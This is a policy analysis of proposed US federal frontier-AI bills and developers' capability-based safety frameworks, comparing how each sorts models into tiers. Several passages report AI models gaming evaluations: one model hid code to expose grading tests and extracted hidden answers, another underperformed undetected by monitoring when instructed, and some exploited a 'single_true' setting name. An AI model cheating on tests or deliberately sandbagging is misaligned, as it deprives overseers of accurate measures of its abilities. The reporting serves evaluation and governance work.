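Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, although members have proposed several. Most of the bills with a published threshold use 10^26 operations, as California and New York do, and differ mainly in what they add to it. The most detailed of them, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, also tests how much a company spends on developing AI.

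The simplest bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses only a compute threshold. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require anyone who develops an AI system using more than 10^26 operations to enter an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before releasing the system. Only Congress could change the definition of a covered system.

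Under this bill, a start-up that crossed the compute threshold would have the same duties as Google. Heim and Koessler advise against attaching heavy duties to a measure as crude as compute, but the programme would be manageable while few models cross the threshold. By CSIS's count, the department would have had three models to examine in May 2026. The fixed definition is harder to defend, because if better algorithms produced a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the department could not make its developer take part, even if officials knew about the danger.

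### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from SB 53. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

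| Tier | Trigger | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had at least $1 billion in AI development spending and over $50 million in revenue in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
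| Very large frontier developer | Also had at least $10 billion in AI development spending and over $5 billion in revenue in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

A company calculates both totals on the first day of each month. The lower spending threshold averages about $333 million a year and the upper one about $3.3 billion. Monthly checks can bring a fast-growing company into a tier sooner than SB 53, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year. They also let a company drop out, so one that spent $1.2 billion on AI in 2027 and almost nothing afterwards would leave the large tier during 2030.

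The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in the top tier.

### What counts as development spending

The FRONTIER Act counts everything a company spends on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whereas SB 1047 counted the cost of compute for a single training run. At the $139 million price in the SB 1047 example, a developer could pay for seven training runs of 10^26 operations before its spending reached $1 billion, though salaries and research would presumably get it there sooner.

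The company's accounting method doesn't matter. If it buys $900 million of chips, the full price apparently counts when it pays, even if its accounts spread the cost over five years. A competitor that rents the same chips would reach the threshold more slowly.

The bill does not explain how to divide spending that has two purposes. Suppose a company buys $1.2 billion of chips and uses them half the time to train models and half the time to answer customers' questions. Running a finished model is not on the list of activities that count. If the company counts only half the price, or $600 million, it stays in the lowest tier.

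The total also covers all AI, not just frontier models. A carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving software would enter the large tier as soon as it started training one general model above 10^26 operations, even if that model cost only $100 million.

The bill adds the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own, but its definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. The definition requires one company to control another "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a laboratory that a large corporation owns directly is not that corporation's affiliate, so only the laboratory's own revenue and spending would count. A court might well reject this reading, and the sponsors could easily fix the wording.

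In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a good case for regulating large developers instead of particular models. American law often takes this company-level approach in finance and insurance. A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, and a training-compute threshold counts neither. They also expect thresholds based on a model's characteristics to go out of date quickly and to be difficult for an agency to update.

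The FRONTIER Act follows this advice only in its upper tiers. A company's spending doesn't matter until it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that spent $10 billion on a series of models just below that threshold would have no duties under the Act.

### From a published report to a licensed assessor

A developer in the lowest tier reports mostly the same simple facts about a new model as under SB 53. It must also describe any risk assessments it made under its frontier AI framework, but only large developers have to write a framework. A developer in the lowest tier could therefore have nothing to report about whether its model is dangerous.

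A large developer would have to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess its models against them, much as under SB 53. The outside auditor would then check whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. However, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for a framework's contents.

In the top tier, an independent verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, the organisation must show the Under Secretary which benchmarks and methods it will use. It reports at least every six months, and each report starts a timetable:

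1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the assessor how it will correct any problems.
2. Within seven more days, the assessor gives an opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends a response to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when a developer must take corrective action. The bill itself does not require the developer to make every correction the assessor recommends, so how strict the top tier is would depend largely on those rules.

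A model passes if the assessor finds that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model can pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The assessor has to estimate both the benefits and the risk, which is much harder than checking a company's accounts.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power applies to any frontier developer, regardless of spending. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage.

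The Secretary can first issue a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgment and without a technical assessment. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. If the Commerce Department has published relevant evaluation methods, the Secretary must apply them before issuing a final order.

Emergency orders work like a further tier, triggered by a judgment of danger. But the government would have better information about developers in the top tier. Only they have assessors, who must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute points out that for all other developers the government would rely on incident reports, which nobody has to pass on to the Secretary. It also notes that the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents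 in an investigation.

An order also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, whatever their compute. This restores part of the distillation rule that New York dropped from RAISE. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop a competitor that had independently distilled the same model.

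The bill would give the Secretary no power over a dangerous model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, unless it derived from a suspended model. For models above that threshold, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to impose restrictions because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Officials have already restricted models without using any such threshold. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department used its export-control powers, and it's unclear whether the bill would prevent a similar order issued for another national-security reason.

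### Thresholds that officials can only raise

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted.

Under the same section, the Under Secretary must choose thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, considering factors that include advances in algorithms and hardware. These instructions conflict with the limit on the Under Secretary's power, because better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, not to raise it. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations became dangerous in 2028, the Under Secretary could publish a finding that they were dangerous but could not extend the law to them.

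If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would no longer count as a frontier model. Its developer would have no reporting duties for it, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it.

States could not easily fill the gap. The bill bars them from imposing new duties on any AI developer, even one the federal law does not cover, for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. A developer with a dangerous model below the federal threshold might therefore have no duties in these areas under federal or state law.

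There is a reasonable case for the limit because it assures smaller companies that an official cannot bring them under the law without a vote in Congress, and it stops an agency from widening its own authority. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which fits this purpose. But Congress can be slow to act, and a threshold that is too high leaves dangerous models without oversight. The Canary Institute wants the sponsors to let officials lower the compute threshold.

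The Responsible Advanced AI Act had the opposite bias, while SB 1047 would have let officials move its compute thresholds in either direction.

### The change from revenue to spending

Seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a longer House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Both of its tiers had a revenue minimum. A frontier developer was one with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. For a large frontier developer, the revenue threshold was $500 million, as in SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws, notes that the states have no revenue minimum for the lower tier.

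The July bill treats some developers very differently. Each developer in this table has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has had steady revenue for three years.

| Developer | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue; $3 billion spent on AI over three years | No duties as a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| $40 million in revenue a year; $2 billion spent over three years | No duties as a frontier developer | Large |
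| $600 million in revenue a year; $800 million spent over three years | Large | Frontier developer |
| $3 billion in revenue a year; $12 billion spent over three years | Large | Very large |

The sponsors' summary lists the new thresholds but doesn't explain the change. The Canary Institute suggests that the change was meant to close a gap in the June draft, which would have let a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales train frontier models without any duties. It had called this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up Safe Superintelligence has a very high valuation but has published little about its work. Under the July bill, such a laboratory has at least the basic duties.

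The July bill closes only part of this gap. The developer in the first row spends three times the threshold for the large tier but stays in the lowest tier, because moving up also requires $50 million in revenue. It could train very capable models for its own use for years without having to publish a framework or hire an auditor. If the sponsors wanted to cover laboratories with no sales, a spending test alone would have worked better.

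The change also means that fewer developers need a licensed assessor. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes the June draft as requiring large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to be audited twice a year by licensed assessors. The July bill requires licensed assessors only for the very large tier. The developer in the third row would have needed one under the June draft, but under the July bill it needs neither a licensed assessor nor an ordinary auditor.

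### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic also proposed a federal law, with a lower compute threshold and only one tier. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, recommends covering developers that meet both of these conditions:

- They develop AI models that need more than 10^25 operations to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

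Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the same test. Because the second condition uses "or", a laboratory with no sales but $2 billion in annual research spending is subject to the full duties, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves it in the lowest tier.

Each proposal covers some developers that the other doesn't. A company with $600 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations meets Anthropic's test but not the FRONTIER Act's. A company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, $400 million in annual revenue and $400 million in annual AI spending is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but outside Anthropic's framework. The FRONTIER Act adds up three years of spending, so its $1 billion threshold is much easier to reach than Anthropic's annual one.

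The framework acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute in future and that a capability threshold may then make sense. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. One duty already depends on capabilities. A developer must publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, when it releases a model materially more capable in a listed risk area than any of its earlier models.

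Anthropic turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft also uses the 10^25 threshold. It is less certain that the draft keeps the test of revenue or research spending, because Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes that test from the framework.

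The draft would give the government less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. According to CNA, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The risk would have to be imminent, exceed the same thresholds for deaths or damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

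Critics focused on these powers, and Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects several reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, with almost no rulemaking power and no licensing of auditors. He suggests that someone who took safety seriously might still limit these powers out of distrust of the executive branch. If the lack of rulemaking extends to the definitions, the draft also drops the annual review in Anthropic's framework, and Congress would have to correct an outdated threshold itself. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047, objects that the agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

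### Sacks's objection to the 10^25 line

David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, attacked the draft from the other side in a post on 17 October, which 24/7 Wall St. quotes. He asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

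He has a point about the number, since CSIS counts several times as many models above 10^25 operations as above 10^26, and many start-ups could afford a 10^25 training run, which costs roughly $14 million.

His prediction about start-ups is much less convincing if the draft keeps the second half of the framework's test. A start-up could then train any number of models above 10^25 without being covered, unless it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research. Very few start-ups do either, so "most of Silicon Valley" greatly exaggerates how many companies would be covered soon.

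Still, the test could cover more companies than it first appears to. The framework does not define "AI-derived revenue", so more of ordinary software companies' sales might count as they add AI to their products, while the $500 million figure rises only with inflation. The framework also doesn't say whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model has itself developed a model above the 10^25 compute threshold. If fine-tuning counts, a software company with $600 million in sales could be covered after cheaply modifying Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the threshold. A clear definition of revenue and a rule for modified models would answer this part of the objection without raising the compute threshold.

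Anthropic seems not to have answered Sacks directly. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded to four main criticisms of the draft in a statement included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. They concerned state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm required and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents; none concerned the compute line.

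Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, had earlier told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue in state bills. WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now requires billions of dollars. That supports a narrower version of Sacks's claim, that the law reaches a few very well-funded start-ups.

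### Where the federal proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a separate bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that they have drafted a text on catastrophic risks. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites Reuters, the negotiators want the government to be able to block the release of models it considers unsafe, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. No public text appears to show whether compute, spending or something else would determine which models the bill covers.

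Democrats won control of Congress in November and plan a series of AI bills starting in January. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to slow, suspend or shut down AI products.

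Anthropic's position has changed since October. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises. The principles include a risk assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a government power to block training as well as release.

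## Developers' safety frameworks: tiers set by evaluated capability

The leading AI companies already sort their own models into tiers by evaluated capability instead of compute or spending. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's current policy also relies on capability thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. SB 53 now gives these policies some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

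A model's level determines which safeguards it needs. At the Critical level, OpenAI must apply them during development, not just before release.

### From a threshold in words to a tier

OpenAI's process is easiest to follow for biological risk, where it publishes both the scores and the thresholds. The example here is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the most capable model the company had widely released by September 2026. OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.

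OpenAI assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory skill, particularly not knowing what to do when an experiment fails. It therefore gives its models four tests of that skill and compares the results with "indicative thresholds" based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
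| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two of the four thresholds on its ordinary scores and three on its adjusted scores, which count every refusal as correct. The additional threshold was on the tacit-knowledge test, where the adjustment raised its score from 63.3% (38 of 60 questions) to 90% (54 of 60), so the model refused or only partly answered about 16 questions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a low ordinary score may reflect that training rather than a lack of knowledge. The adjusted score gives an upper limit on what the model knows.

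SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. On the 60-question test, that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

OpenAI does not specify how many of the four thresholds a model must exceed to count as High. Astra would be High on its ordinary scores if one were enough, as under the 80% rule in the Responsible Advanced AI Act, but would not be High even on its adjusted scores if all four were required. OpenAI also considered outside tests, red-teaming and earlier laboratory studies, and decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution.

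The Critical level is for models that could help experts develop new and highly dangerous threats, or could complete the whole process without people. OpenAI used four prediction tests for this level, including one on how mutations change a protein's function, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. These thresholds have weaker support than the ones for High. OpenAI describes three of them as difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

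### How Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI had come to that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

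On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI made the designation on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and published the detailed results with the model's release two days later. Its evidence included these tests, some of which compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

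| Test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | Full marks | Astra may have learned about the flaws in training |
| A newer version, with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended | Far more working exploits than Sol, plus two previously unknown flaws | Covers only one piece of software |
| An attack on a widely used browser | Working exploit after 29 hours | The first target lacked some normal protections, though Astra adapted the exploit to the official version in 12 more hours |
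| An attack on a well-defended operating system | Working exploit within 12 hours | One system |
| Outside tests by the security company Irregular | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against 34 for Sol | No success against fully hardened targets, and none of the seven hardest challenges solved |

The browser and operating-system trials come closest to meeting the definition of Critical. OpenAI's experts supervised them for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. However, the trials covered two products, while the definition refers to "many" systems.

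Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which also counts against the designation. OpenAI reports this result but doesn't explain how it weighed Irregular's finding against its own trials. Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does, or it may have given the model less time and computing power. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 additional agents in its own trials.

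OpenAI gives no passing score that would have settled the model's classification. Its decision was reasonable, but a company in a hurry to release the same model could have cited Irregular's result to justify leaving the model at High. An outsider would have had trouble proving that company wrong. For the same reason, California's Attorney General would find it hard to challenge a classification under SB 53.

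OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the designation because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

### Moving a model up as a precaution

Two of OpenAI's three classifications of Astra were partly precautionary. In cybersecurity, OpenAI applied stricter controls for 25 days before deciding that the model was Critical. In biology, it still treats Astra as High but says that further laboratory studies may change this. In AI self-improvement, it placed Astra below High. On one test, the model solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, below the indicative threshold.

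OpenAI had already described extra safeguards and testing in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology.

A precautionary rule keeps a model in the lower tier only if the developer shows that it lacks a dangerous ability. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 put much the same burden on developers that wanted its exemption. Such a rule reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but it depends on tests hard enough for a harmless model to fail. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for the High cyber level because recent models do too well on them, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests for the same reason. Without harder tests, more models will move to the higher tier by default.

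A company can decide how much doubt about a model's safety justifies the cost of stricter safeguards. A law would have to set that threshold. Otherwise, an official could put almost any strong model in the upper tier by saying that the tests had not ruled out a danger.

### One model on both sides of a 16-hour line

A precise numerical threshold may not remove this uncertainty. For example, a law could place a model in its upper tier if its time horizon were at least 16 hours, or two working days. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon using a set of software tasks.

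Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Tier under a 16-hour threshold |
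|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lower |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Upper |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported | Upper |

Each method has some merit. A model that gets the answer by cheating hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure could underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success treats the ability to cheat as evidence that the model can do the task. Excluding these attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

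Even if a law specified METR's standard method, the 16-hour threshold would fall inside the confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the tier would depend on who had the burden of proof. Sol would stay in the lower tier if a regulator had to show with 95% confidence that it was above the threshold, but would move up if OpenAI had to show with the same confidence that it was below. The burden of proof would also decide the tier if METR left out the cheating attempts.

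METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This may well be right, but it was an expert judgment, made without a usable number from the main test.

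The evaluation also shows how much an outside tester can depend on the developer. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Why scores can be too low or too high

Because testing may not bring out everything a model can do, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. For some tests it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator that could test only the public version would probably get lower scores.

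A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI has studied how often its models think about how they will be graded. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without being detected by monitoring. Evaluators therefore can't rely on monitoring alone to tell a weak model from one that is deliberately underperforming, though this result does not show that Astra underperforms without instructions.

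Scores can also overstate a model's capability. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the details of a known flaw. Astra failed to exploit it but completed the task by recalling and exploiting a different known flaw. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early versions of the model inferred that there was only one because the name of a setting on the test computer included "single_true".

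None of these problems affects a count of training operations, because a model can't change that figure by refusing, cheating or holding back. A developer can still misreport its compute.

### METR's screen for developers below the frontier

Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive, and a company well behind the frontier may not need them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated template for such companies, proposes using ordinary benchmark scores to decide. Under the template, a developer can consider its model safe from catastrophic risk without further tests if all of these conditions hold:

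- The model scores below a set limit on every general benchmark, covering areas such as knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below a set limit on every low-cost test related to a particular danger, such as questions about laboratory protocols or tasks that involve finding flaws in software.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If the model fails any condition, the developer must begin more intensive tests and adopt safeguards that match the results. METR leaves the limits blank and lists the scores of older models as a guide. GPT-4o, for example, scored 76.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. If a company set its limit for MATH at 70%, a model that scored 72% would need the intensive tests even if it was below every other limit.

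Under the Responsible Advanced AI Act, a single benchmark score could also move a model to a higher tier, but the developer then needed permits to continue. METR's template requires more tests instead, so a false alarm is much less of a burden for the developer.

The screen could also identify some dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss. A small distilled model that performed as well as a much larger one would exceed the limits despite its low training compute. The condition on chemical and biological data covers some of the specialised models that SB 53 and the EU AI Act leave out.

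The main weakness of fixed limits is that they go out of date. METR's example uses the frontier of early 2024, and most new general-purpose models from serious developers would probably exceed that level today. A company could raise the limits, but it would need evidence that models at the new level were still harmless. Developers also have an incentive to have their models score low. The template partly counters this by requiring them to make a serious effort to elicit capabilities when they test models as agents, and to consult an outside auditor regularly.

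The template still uses compute. The developer uses results from its models to forecast how much training compute would take a future model past the limits, which gives it time to prepare. After the first intensive evaluation, it repeats the evaluation at least every six months and for any model trained with at least four times as much "effective compute", which normally means compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the last model tested used 2 × 10^25 operations, a new one would need testing at 8 × 10^25, or at 4 × 10^25 if its algorithms were twice as efficient.

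### Executive Order 14409: a secret cyber threshold

Executive Order 14409 also selects models by capability, but the National Security Agency's classified threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that was very useful for making a pathogen but poor at hacking would not meet the threshold. According to the Federal Register, the order doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

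The order does not say what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies had until 1 August to define the term. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework, according to The Next Web, but Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that the administration did not plan to publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the system covers as an open question in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

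Even OpenAI, which was in regular contact with the government, was unsure how the test would work. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico one issue was "when do you hit the capability threshold?"

A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, so a classified benchmark is less likely to produce inflated scores like the one OpenAI suspects on ExploitBench. But outsiders can't tell whether the officials dealt with refusals, cheating and weak elicitation.

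### OpenAI's blueprint: capability without a number

OpenAI proposed a federal law in the same week as the order. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses capability to decide which models and developers face the strictest requirements, but gives no figures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before their public release. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would also need regular assessments by CAISI-certified organisations.

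Other duties would probably depend on compute and revenue. OpenAI wants annual audits for "large frontier developers", a term from the state laws, and wants Congress to build on those laws. If Congress kept the state definitions, the blueprint would use compute to decide who is covered and capability to decide when stricter duties apply.

CAISI could recommend changes to a model or its safeguards but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A mistake about whether a model belonged in the upper tier would therefore matter less, at least to the developer, than it would under a permit system.

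CAISI would also need a way to identify the most capable models before evaluating them. It could use ordinary benchmark scores, as in METR's template, or a compute threshold, but OpenAI's blueprint does not choose between the two.

In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" either, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. There are also no agreed ways to measure AI self-improvement or loss of control. CAISI would develop these methods with the companies whose models it would test. Khan also warns that start-ups might face heavy costs as soon as they crossed the threshold, and says nobody can judge how serious this would be until the threshold is known.

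Her most serious concern is timing. OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that immediately, but the tests might take years to build, and in the meantime neither set of rules would work properly. OpenAI partly anticipates this by proposing that mandatory evaluations begin only once CAISI has enough expertise, and that state laws be replaced only once the federal framework is "in place". But a framework could be legally in place long before anyone could measure the capabilities it depends on. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI's tests are ready.

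## Five models sorted under each scheme

To make the schemes easier to compare, this section applies each one to the same five models. The models and their makers are invented. Revenue and AI spending are totals for the past 36 months, and training costs assume $2 per chip-hour, as in the SB 1047 example.

- Model A is a general model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations for $417 million. Its company has earned $20 billion, including well over $500 million in the last calendar year, and spent $15 billion on AI.
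- Model B is a general model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations for $83 million. It equals A on tests of dangerous capability. Its company has earned $300 million, spent $2 billion on AI and never trained a larger model.
- Model C is a small general model that a start-up distilled from A with 4 × 10^24 operations for $5.6 million.
- Model D is a copy of A that another firm fine-tuned with 4 × 10^25 operations for $56 million.
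- Model E is a specialised biology model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations for $2.8 million. It designs proteins and cannot hold a conversation or write code.

The capability-only scheme is also invented, but its threshold is similar to those that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds in developers' policies. A model enters the upper tier if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, which is close to the criterion for OpenAI's High level. Tests have shown that A and B can do this. Nobody has tested C, D or E.

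| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act | High concern | High concern | Medium, or high if tests show a dangerous ability | Probably high | Medium, or high if it has a dangerous ability |
| SB 1047 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | No tier | No tier | Unclear, probably no tier | No tier |
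| RAISE as passed | Covered | Not covered | A frontier model, but its maker has no duties | Maker has no duties | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | General-purpose, or systemic risk if capable enough | Probably no new provider | No tier |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | No tier | No tier | Unclear | No tier |
| Capability-only | Upper | Upper | Depends on tests | Probably upper | Probably lower |

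Every scheme covers A, which is well above all the thresholds. But the cost tests in SB 1047 and RAISE would eventually have stopped covering such a model. At the rate of price decline that Heim and Koessler cite, the same training run would cost less than $100 million after a little over four years.

### B: A's abilities with a fifth of the compute

SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act all leave B out because its training did not use more than 10^26 operations. B also fails the $100 million cost test in SB 1047 and RAISE. Its company meets the FRONTIER Act's financial tests for a large frontier developer, with six times the required revenue and twice the required spending, but those tests apply only once the company has a model above the compute threshold.

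Another 5 × 10^25 operations, costing about $69 million, would take B past the 10^26 threshold, and SB 1047 and RAISE would then cover it. Its company would have to publish SB 53's short report, and under the FRONTIER Act it would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations to avoid such added requirements. Doing so usually means giving up some capability, but B's company has good enough methods that it gives up nothing on the tests that matter.

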